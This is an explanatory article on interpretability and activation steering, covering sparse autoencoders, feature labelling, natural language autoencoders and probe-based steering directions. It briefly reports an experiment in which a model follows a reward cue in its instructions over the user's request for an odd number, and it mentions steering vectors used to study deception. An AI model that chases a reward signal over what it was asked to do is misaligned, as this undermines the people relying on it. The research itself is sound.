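# Steering language models by their concept features, and what it shows about interpretability

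## What is a concept feature, and what does steering with one involve?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, and interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers mean. Researchers have found that some patterns among the numbers are associated with recognisable concepts, such as a landmark, a mistake in computer code or flattery. Strengthening or weakening such a pattern while the model runs can change what the model writes. Researchers call this steering. It doesn't change the prompt or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training fixed.

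In the best-known case, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet associated with the Golden Gate Bridge (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). When they amplified it far beyond its normal range, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. It is harder to say how much this proves about anyone's understanding of the model. That depends on exactly what the researchers changed, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

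### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new contribution from what it receives. The model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token, selects a token, appends it to the text and runs again. An activation is the list that the model computes at one layer for one token. A list of n numbers is also a vector, or an arrow in a space of n dimensions, and nearly all reasoning about steering is about these vectors.

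Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. Feed-forward layers, or MLP layers, work on each position separately, and their hidden units are the model's neurons. Information flows only forwards through the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with two sentences that both begin "The bar", one about closing time and one about metal. At the token "bar", the model cannot yet tell which meaning is intended, because the words that settle it come later. An activation therefore reflects a token and the text before it.

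Most steering work relies on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer takes its input from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

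Steering is simple to implement because when a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream halfway through the model, every later layer receives it in the same way as it receives the contributions of earlier layers. Even a single neuron's contribution is a vector added to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each MLP neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's current activation.

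### Concepts as directions

Steering with a concept requires a vector that represents the concept, and it is not obvious that such a vector exists. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that it does. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) breaks the hypothesis into two parts. Decomposability means that one can describe an activation using components that make sense independently. Linearity means that each component corresponds to a direction. If two concepts with directions d₁ and d₂ are present at strengths a₁ and a₂, the activation contains a₁d₁ + a₂d₂.

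Part of the motivation for the hypothesis that models store concepts linearly is an old result about word vectors, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Another reason is the architecture of neural networks. Most of a network's computation consists of linear operations, and a neuron in the next layer can pick up a linearly stored concept in a single step. The hypothesis covers only how a model stores a concept, and detecting the concept can still be complex. For example, a model may need many layers of nonlinear computation to establish that a sentence is sarcastic.

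In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah restated the linear representation hypothesis as two rules: concepts combine by addition, and a concept's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector. These rules allow a concept to occupy several dimensions, as a cyclic one like the days of the week might, as long as it still adds and scales. Olah was not confident that the definitions would last. Steering more or less assumes both rules, since it adds a direction to add a concept and adds more of that direction to get more of the concept. The hypothesis is still disputed, and *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes steering vectors that break both rules.

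A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but language models seem to handle far more concepts than that. A second hypothesis, called the superposition hypothesis, is that they represent concepts with directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially with n.

The drawback is that concepts interfere with each other. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a small example with five directions evenly spaced in a plane, so that neighbours are 72° apart. Suppose two neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1. Measuring the activation along the first direction should give 1, but it gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, because the second direction partly overlaps with the first. This error is tolerable when few concepts are present at a time.

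Elhage and colleagues saw superposition emerge in very small networks that they trained to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts occurred often, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. The experiment shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

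If it does carry over, steering is subject to the same interference. When two concepts' directions have a cosine of 0.05, which is close to perpendicular, a push of 40 units along one shifts the reading on the other by 2 units. In a large model, the same push would shift the readings on a great many other concepts in this way.

Superposition also became the standard explanation for why some neurons respond to several unrelated things, as earlier researchers had observed. That explanation is now disputed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's own neurons describe its computation about as sparsely as the learned units meant to replace them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the original evidence, and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the language model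 Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata offers the argument as a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. The dispute is about where to look for good directions, and the arithmetic of steering is the same wherever they come from.

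### Features

The features discussed here are the learned units of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. Each feature has an activation level, f(x), which the autoencoder computes from the model's activation x, and a direction, d, which the autoencoder multiplies by f(x) and adds to the reconstruction. The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. Training doesn't name the features, so their labels are short descriptions added afterward, usually by a language model that has looked at the texts on which the feature is active.

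"Feature" also has an older, looser sense. In *Toy Models*, Elhage and colleagues use it for a property of the input that a network represents, and they consider three definitions without committing to any. A feature in the autoencoder sense is easier to define because it corresponds to specific weights in the autoencoder, but it may not match anything the model itself uses.

### Adding and clamping

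The simplest intervention is addition. The researcher picks a direction d and a strength α, and replaces the activation x with

x' = x + αd

Levine illustrates steering with the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table". A vector steers towards the plural if adding it to the activation at the last token raises the probability of "are" relative to "is". A probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier that predicts from the activation whether the subject is plural, without changing anything in the model. A direction that works well for steering may not work well for probing, and vice versa.

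With a feature from a sparse autoencoder there is another option, clamping, which holds the feature's activation at a chosen value c whatever the input:

x' = x + (c − f(x))d

Addition shifts the activation by the same amount at every token, while clamping shifts it at each token by the amount needed to move the feature from its current level to c. Setting c to zero removes the feature's contribution, and a negative c shifts the activation in the opposite direction, although the autoencoder itself never produces negative levels.

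In practice researchers describe clamping as an edit to the autoencoder's output, and the formula follows from that description in a few lines. Write the autoencoder's reconstruction as

SAE(x) = b + f(x)d + (contributions of all other features)

where b is a constant vector. The reconstruction is imperfect, so there is an error, e = x − SAE(x). Now replace f(x) with c and leave the other features alone. The edited reconstruction is SAE(x) + (c − f(x))d. Add the error back, and since SAE(x) + e is just x, the result is x + (c − f(x))d.

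The error term matters because the autoencoder's reconstruction is incomplete. The reconstructions of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, so up to 35 per cent could be missing. If they had passed on the edited reconstruction without its error, the model would have lost that part too, and they could not have told whether a change in behaviour came from the concept or from this loss. With the error restored, the autoencoder affects the result only through the direction d and the level f(x).

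A small example with invented numbers shows the size of the change. Let the activation have three dimensions, x = (1, 2, 3), and let the feature's direction be d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. Suppose the feature's activation on this token is 0.5, and the highest activation anyone has observed for it is 4. Clamping to ten times the maximum means c = 40, so the push is 40 − 0.5 = 39.5 units along d:

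(c − f(x))d = 39.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (23.7, 31.6, 0)

x' = (24.7, 33.6, 3)

The activation's length rises from about 3.7 to about 41.8. At this strength, clamping gives almost the same vector as plain addition with α = 40 would.

The intervention leaves the third coordinate at 3, but that coordinate's share of the vector's length falls from 80 per cent to about 7 per cent. This matters because transformer layers normalise the residual stream before they use it, which roughly means that they rescale it to a standard size. After the rescaling, whatever the model had stored in the third coordinate is less than a tenth of its former size. In a real model, the ratio depends on how large a feature's maximum is compared with the whole activation, and it need not be as extreme as here. The mechanism is the same, though, and it suggests one way in which strong steering can break a model.

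Experience with Claude 3 Sonnet fits this. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token position, mostly to values between −10 and 10 times a feature's observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. But they usually had to clamp a feature outside its observed range to get an interesting effect. They suspected this was because a concept normally activates several related features, while a clamp changes only one. The right strength also varied by feature, so Jørgensen and Hansen, who use the same procedure, choose it separately for each one.

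### What progress could mean

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the mechanisms inside neural networks in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals. A steering result could count towards that aim in at least four ways, and discussions of steering often fail to distinguish them.

Steering could show that a method finds concepts nobody specified in advance, which matters because researchers can guess wrong about which concepts a network uses. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked inside it for a record of black and white pieces, but it represented the current player's pieces and the opponent's. A method that starts from a list of expected concepts can miss a representation like this.

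A feature might be active on every mention of a bridge and have no effect on what the model writes next, so the texts that activate a feature cannot show whether it causes behaviour. Researchers can test this by changing the feature's activation, at least for the prompts and strengths they try. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a causal experiment for this reason.

Someone who turns up a feature until the output changes has found a cause of that change, but may not have been able to predict which feature would work, at what strength, or what else would change. Levine defines a steerable system as one whose behaviour people can modify "in predictable ways" by simple interventions at runtime, and judges current activation steering often brittle and unreliable. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a study of whether a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict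 that it will steer.

Usefulness means doing some task better than simpler methods do it, including methods that involve no understanding of the model's internals, such as asking the model for a poem about baseball. A method could be useful in this sense even if its inventors didn't know how it works, and a feature that does worse than a prompt could still be a real discovery with a real causal effect. Templeton and colleagues said explicitly in 2024 that they wanted to establish that features have the causal effects one would expect, and they left a rigorous comparison with other ways of steering to later work.

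## How are features found without labelled examples?

Researchers can find a direction for a concept by comparing activations on texts with and without it, but only for concepts that somebody has thought of. Dictionary learning starts from unlabelled activations instead. It searches for a large set of directions, called a dictionary, from which a few can be added at suitable strengths to approximate almost any activation. If a model builds its activations from a few concept directions at a time, those directions should make a good dictionary.

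In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer. In general, 512 activations are not enough to determine the strengths of 131,072 features, because infinitely many combinations fit equally well. The strengths can be determined if nearly all of them are zero, although computing the exact answer is still intractable for large problems.

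Bricken and colleagues therefore settled for an approximate method, the sparse autoencoder, which could handle the 8 billion activations they trained on. They also saw its limited power as an advantage, because a more powerful algorithm might find directions that the model itself cannot access, whereas a sparse autoencoder has much the same structure as one of the model's own MLP layers. Cunningham and colleagues arrived at the approach independently in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

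### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder computes each feature's activation level from the model's activation x. For feature i it has a list of weights wᵢ and a constant bᵢ:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The product wᵢ · x measures how far the activation points along wᵢ, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then produces the reconstruction, written SAE(x) earlier and x̂ here:

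x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … 

Each feature thus has two vectors, one that the encoder uses to detect it and one, dᵢ, that the decoder uses to write it. Steering uses the second. Training adjusts all of these numbers together to minimise a loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the levels of all the features, each multiplied by the length of its direction, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Without the lengths, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every level and doubling the length of every direction.

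A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows what the penalty does. Suppose the dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1, and the activation is x = (3, 4). Both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃ equal x, so both have zero reconstruction error. The penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so the loss is lower when a single feature represents x.

The L1 penalty also makes the levels too low. With λ = 2, the loss from using d₃ at level f is (5 − f)² + 2f, which is smallest at f = 4 even though the correct level is 5. In this simple case, the penalty lowers each level by λ/2, or to zero if the concept's true level is below λ/2.

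Later variants avoid this by changing how a feature switches off. A TopK autoencoder keeps the K highest levels on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature, sets levels below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Its loss can then penalise the number of active features, known as L0, instead of the sum of their levels. In the example, the loss for d₃ is now (5 − f)² + 2 at any positive level, and the minimum is at the correct value of 5. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in *Gemma Scope 2* that both variants better separate choosing which features are active from estimating how strong they are.

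The number of active features changes in whole steps, so ordinary gradient-based training cannot optimise it directly. McDougall and colleagues therefore use an approximate gradient for the thresholds. They also aim for a target number of active features rather than as few as possible. An extra penalty on features that are active too often removed every feature active on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

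### The Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders

Templeton and colleagues used the L1 version on Claude 3 Sonnet. They took activations from halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. They chose the residual stream because it is smaller than an MLP layer, so working with it takes less compute, and because it collects the outputs of many layers. A single concept may be spread over several layers' outputs, and in theory using the residual stream reduces this problem.

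The computation needed for training grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so the team ran smaller experiments to find the best balance between the two. As computation increased, the loss fell roughly as a power law, and the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these trends to choose the length of the largest run.

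| Autoencoder | Features | Dead features | Live features (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The earlier figures, an average of fewer than 300 active features per token and at least 65 per cent of the variance explained, hold for all three autoencoders. A feature counts as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Most dead features are probably wasted capacity, although a few might respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. The biggest autoencoder has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 12 times as many live ones. Bricken and colleagues had reduced the problem in their small model by periodically resetting dead units to match activations that the autoencoder rebuilt badly. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to help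 here too.

The unexplained variance is harder to interpret. Some of it may come from concepts that have no feature, some from structure that no sum of directions captures, and some from the L1 penalty, which lowers the levels of features that the autoencoder did find. A share of variance also doesn't measure importance, since a small part of an activation can have a large effect on what the model does next.

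McDougall and colleagues therefore also measure how much worse a model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. They compared autoencoders trained on the residual stream with others trained on the outputs of attention and MLP layers. The unexplained variance was roughly the same in all three places, but replacing activations in the residual stream consistently harmed predictions more. Two autoencoders that each explain 65 per cent of the variance can therefore damage the model's behaviour by quite different amounts.

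### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

A more direct test of completeness is to look for features that represent concepts the model certainly knows. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest autoencoder. To check for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active features on the last token and had Claude describe what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept.

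They repeated this with 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often its name occurred in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. A concept became more likely than not to have its own feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is a little under one occurrence per 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens should therefore require around a billion live features, more than 80 times as many as the largest autoencoder had. The training data would probably have to grow in proportion.

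The autoencoders' training text closely resembled Claude's, so the experiment doesn't show whether a concept's frequency matters in the autoencoders' text or in Claude's. If it matters in the autoencoders' text, researchers could find rare concepts more easily by training autoencoders on text that is rich in them. The reconstruction may also contain a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together specify New York City. There would then be no single "New York City" feature to amplify.

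Dictionary size also affects how finely the autoencoder divides a concept. The 1M autoencoder has one San Francisco feature. The 4M has two in the same region of activation space, and the 34M has eleven, each for something more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting. Larger dictionaries also add concepts that smaller ones lack, such as a group of earthquake features that appears in the 4M and 34M autoencoders and has no counterpart in the 1M. So the number of features a concept has is partly a fact about the autoencoder, and someone who clamps "the" San Francisco feature makes a different intervention in each of the three. (Whether retraining an autoencoder of the same size gives the same features is a separate problem.)

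### How features get their labels

Training an autoencoder produces units that are numbered but not labelled. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, is number 31,164,353 in the largest autoencoder. People can't read through millions of units by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels.

Researchers can also use a language model to test a label. McDougall and colleagues give a model a feature's label and a shuffled list of texts, and ask which texts activate the feature. A label scores well if the model sorts the texts correctly. By this measure, features that activate less often tend to have slightly better labels.

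Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus rate texts from 0 (the label is unrelated to the text) to 3 (the label matches exactly). They did this for about 1,000 activations of each of four features, which they had picked for being easy to interpret. Strong activations matched the labels very well and weak ones less so. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is weakly active on other bridges and tourist attractions. This could mean that the model uses activation strength to represent relatedness or confidence, or it could be an imperfection of the autoencoder.

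These ratings show whether the concept is present when the feature is active. The converse, that the feature is active whenever the concept is present, is harder to establish because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check, using the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. Nobody has run even this check for most features, so an inactive feature is weak evidence that its concept is absent.

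A label that fits the first few examples can also be too narrow. One feature in the 1M autoencoder was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was not active on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general detector of typing errors. It was also active on division by zero and invalid inputs. The researchers labelled it "errors in code", though they suspected that many other features represent particular kinds of error. They chose the label by inventing cases that would distinguish it from the alternatives, a step that an automatic description based only on a feature's top examples doesn't include.

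### Searching for a particular feature

Examples of the concept come back in at this stage, though usually only a handful. The simplest search uses one prompt. The researcher runs the model on a phrase and looks at the most active features on a chosen token. For "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five in the largest autoencoder were the following:

- the Golden Gate Bridge feature itself
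- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- the names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu

All five are reasonable candidates for a "bridge" feature, and the activation levels alone don't say which one to steer with.

Often the most active features concern punctuation or grammar. To filter these out, Templeton and colleagues used sets of prompts and kept only the features active on all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The same filter works for pictures, because the features respond to them even though the autoencoders were trained only on text. After the team excluded features active on a photograph of Taylor Swift, the Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first for a photograph of the bridge.

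In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) show how much the negatives matter. They looked for features that represent a particular language in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and collected the features that were active in every one of 100 sentences in that language. As negatives they used random sequences of tokens, which contain no language. Almost all the collected features were also active on the random sequences, and discarding those usually left fewer than five per language. Removing the top two from the model's activations made its predictions much worse in that language and hardly affected other languages. The exception was English, where few features survived the filter and removing them did almost nothing, possibly because the model's general concepts are entangled with English.

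Once a researcher has found one relevant feature, they can find others among its neighbours. The features whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to the Golden Gate Bridge feature include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist regions in other countries are further still.

All of these methods find features that are related to a topic. Attribution looks for features that contribute to a particular output. The researcher picks two possible next tokens and takes the difference between the scores that the model gives them. Let g be the gradient of that difference with respect to the activation, which is the rate at which the difference changes as each number in the activation changes. Removing a feature changes the activation by −f(x)d, so its contribution to the difference is approximately

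attribution = f(x) (g · d)

This is only an estimate, because the rest of the model isn't linear. Setting the feature to zero and running the model again gives the exact effect, but that takes a separate run for every feature at every position. The two measures had a correlation of 0.8 in Templeton and colleagues' case studies.

One case compared "Sacramento" with "Albany" as completions of "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The five features whose removal had the largest effect were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, concepts a person might work through to find the answer. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. The ten most active features included three of the ten with the largest effect, while attribution picked out eight of them.

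The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts attribution found only features close to the input or the output. Even so, the example matters for choosing a feature to steer with, because the features most active on a text need not be the ones behind the model's answer.

### Open collections of autoencoders

Claude 3 Sonnet is a proprietary model, so outside researchers could not repeat this work on it. Most use autoencoders that someone else has trained on an open model. Wong and colleagues, for example, used a 2024 set called Llama Scope to analyze Llama 3.1 8B.

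The largest collection from 2025 is Gemma Scope 2, for Google's Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind released it in December 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), an online demonstration where anyone can browse features and their labels. It covers five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Dictionaries range from about 16,000 to 1 million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active features per token. Google said the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*.

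McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of every autoencoder in the set for the chat-trained form of its model, using that model's own replies to users' prompts. The set also includes transcoders and crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features describe a step of computation rather than a state. A crosscoder learns features from several layers at once, to capture concepts spread across them.

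Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team had by then deprioritised fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders. McDougall and colleagues were more interested in using them to debug strange model behaviour than in designing new ones, and they still listed as an open problem how much autoencoders miss and whether it matters in practice. Work on the method continued elsewhere. In June 2026, for instance, Anthropic shared early results on a variant called the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder.

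### Natural language autoencoders

A dictionary can describe an activation only in terms of the features it contains, and someone still has to interpret those features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. Its method turns an activation into text, then rebuilds the activation from that text alone.

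It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation inserted where one token's vector would normally go. It then writes a few short paragraphs. The other copy, the activation reconstructor, reads this text. It contains only the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. If h is the original activation, z the text and AR(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

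‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent, since it has a text as input and a known activation as its target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because the error doesn't pass back smoothly through a choice of words. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

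Training was unstable when it started from plain copies of the model, and the verbalizer's descriptions were nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both copies beforehand on descriptions from Claude Opus 4.5. They gave it snippets of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet stops. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. The reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance after this stage and 60 to 80 per cent after reinforcement learning. The models, layers and scaling all differ from those of the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders, so these figures don't show which method captures more.

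The training rewards only reconstruction and does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early runs without the preliminary stage, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. A further penalty now discourages this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the penalty as growing when the verbalizer's word choices move away from those it made after the preliminary training.

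Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions contained hidden codes. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before reconstruction. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

That meaning is often false in its details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Readers can catch false claims about the text by checking the text, but they can't check claims about what the model is planning or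 suspects this way, and those are the claims that make the method attractive to people who audit models.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give further evidence that better reconstruction does not always mean better descriptions. They trained natural language autoencoders on the open model Qwen3-8B and tested them repeatedly during training. Every score rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving but some scores fell, including one for naming the technique behind a mathematical answer.

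Adding a reward for claims that another model judged to be true made the descriptions substantially more accurate when it was used briefly at the end of training, but made them vague when it was used throughout. The descriptions also contained information that the model couldn't readily report. Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book, more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself.

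This method can express far more specific ideas than a sparse autoencoder can, and it may reach information that a model doesn't store as directions. But it is much less transparent. A feature's level comes from one weighted sum, whereas the verbalizer is a whole language model that could infer things the activation doesn't contain. There's also no way to tell which part of the activation led to which phrase.

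Natural language autoencoders also take a lot of compute. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Reusing one autoencoder for several versions of a model saves some compute. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder explains nearly as much variance in lightly fine-tuned versions of a model as in the original.

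The reconstructor also makes it possible to steer by editing text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally rhymes with "rabbit". At the end of that line, the description of its activation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, Δ, gave them a steering vector, which they added at that one token:

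h' = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. It might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, since the edited description contained that word.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but a line in its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then edited the description at the end of that line so that even numbers brought a penalty, and steered with the difference between the two versions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector, even though the edit had not told it to say odd numbers. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the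 researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

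## How are concept directions built from labelled examples?

A researcher who already knows which concept to steer can build a single direction for it without a dictionary of millions of features. They collect texts with the concept and texts without it, record the model's activations on both, and compute the direction from the difference.

A language model can write suitable texts cheaply. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, used 144 texts per concept. Half were answers that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote to include the concept. The other half were ordinary answers from the model to be steered. Each text cost less than $0.00006, so the training set for one concept cost under a cent.

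### Difference in means

The simplest method averages the activations in each set and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average with the concept and μ₋ the average without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations have two dimensions and that three English sentences produce (0, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 5). Their Chinese translations produce (3, 2), (5, 4) and (7, 6). The averages are (2, 3) for English and (5, 4) for Chinese, so the direction for "Chinese" is

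v = (5, 4) − (2, 3) = (3, 1)

Adding v to the activation of any of the English sentences gives exactly the activation of its translation. The match isn't exact with real activations, but steering with a difference in means relies on the concept shifting the activations of different texts by roughly the same amount.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common on average, but it keeps all their other differences, including those unrelated to the concept. In AxBench, for instance, GPT-4o-mini wrote only the texts with the concept, so the direction may include a little of that model's style. The texts with the concept also came from a single genre (prose, code or mathematics), while the others came from all three. Closely matched texts reduce this problem, but they take more care to produce.

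### Probes, and why detecting differs from steering

A linear probe looks for the direction that best tells the two sets apart. It computes a probability that the concept is present,

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

and training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where y is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the rest. Researchers can then scale w to length 1 and use it as a steering vector.

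For the six sentences above, w = (1, −1) with b = 0 classifies every sentence correctly. w · x is 1 for every Chinese sentence and −1 for every English one, which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling w improves them to 0.88 and 0.12, so the length of w reflects the probe's confidence and doesn't show how strongly to steer. The difference in means is a worse detector here. Its dot products with the English activations are 1, 9 and 17, and with the Chinese ones 11, 19 and 27, so no threshold separates the languages.

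The ranking reverses for steering. Adding (1, −1) to the second English sentence, (2, 3), gives (3, 2), which is the Chinese translation of a different English sentence. Adding it to the first English sentence gives (1, 0), which matches none of the six sentences. The probe would classify both results as Chinese.

This is because the two coordinates rise and fall together within each language, so a detector works best when it subtracts one from the other to cancel this variation. But translation also raises both coordinates. The full shift is (3, 1) = (1, −1) + 2(1, 1), and the probe finds only the (1, −1) part. A direction that reliably detects a concept can therefore capture only a small part of what changes when the concept changes.

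In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) use a similar geometric argument. They find it surprising that directions for detection steer as well as they do. The characters alone are enough to tell English from Chinese, yet they used directions found by classification to make a model answer English questions in Chinese. They regard the link between detection and steering as a fundamental open question.

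### Training a vector on the desired output

Another option is to optimise the steering itself. The researcher adds a vector v to the activations, gives the model a prompt and a desired response, and measures how probable the model makes each token of that response. Gradient descent then changes v, while the model's weights stay fixed, to maximise

Σ log P(yₜ | prompt, earlier response tokens, x → x + v)

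where yₜ is the response's t-th token. Wu and colleagues call the result a supervised steering vector. It needs examples of the desired responses, which take more effort to supply than labels do, but it doesn't need a contrasting set.

Building a concept direction may not need many examples. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors trained on one prompt to raise or lower the probability of one target text. Some of them also affected behaviour on many other inputs. This is useful for studying behaviours such as deception, for which large sets of contrasting examples may not exist. Later work by Wu and others (*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, 2025) trains on preferences between two responses, one with the concept and one without. The aim is for steering towards the concept to make the response containing it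 more likely, and for steering away to have the opposite effect.

The objective depends only on the model's output, so the trained vector need not resemble any representation the model has of the concept. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* with the fine-tuning methods LoRA, which learns small changes to a model's weights, and ReFT, which learns changes to its activations. Both methods learned directions that steered well but detected the same concepts only slightly better than random directions did.

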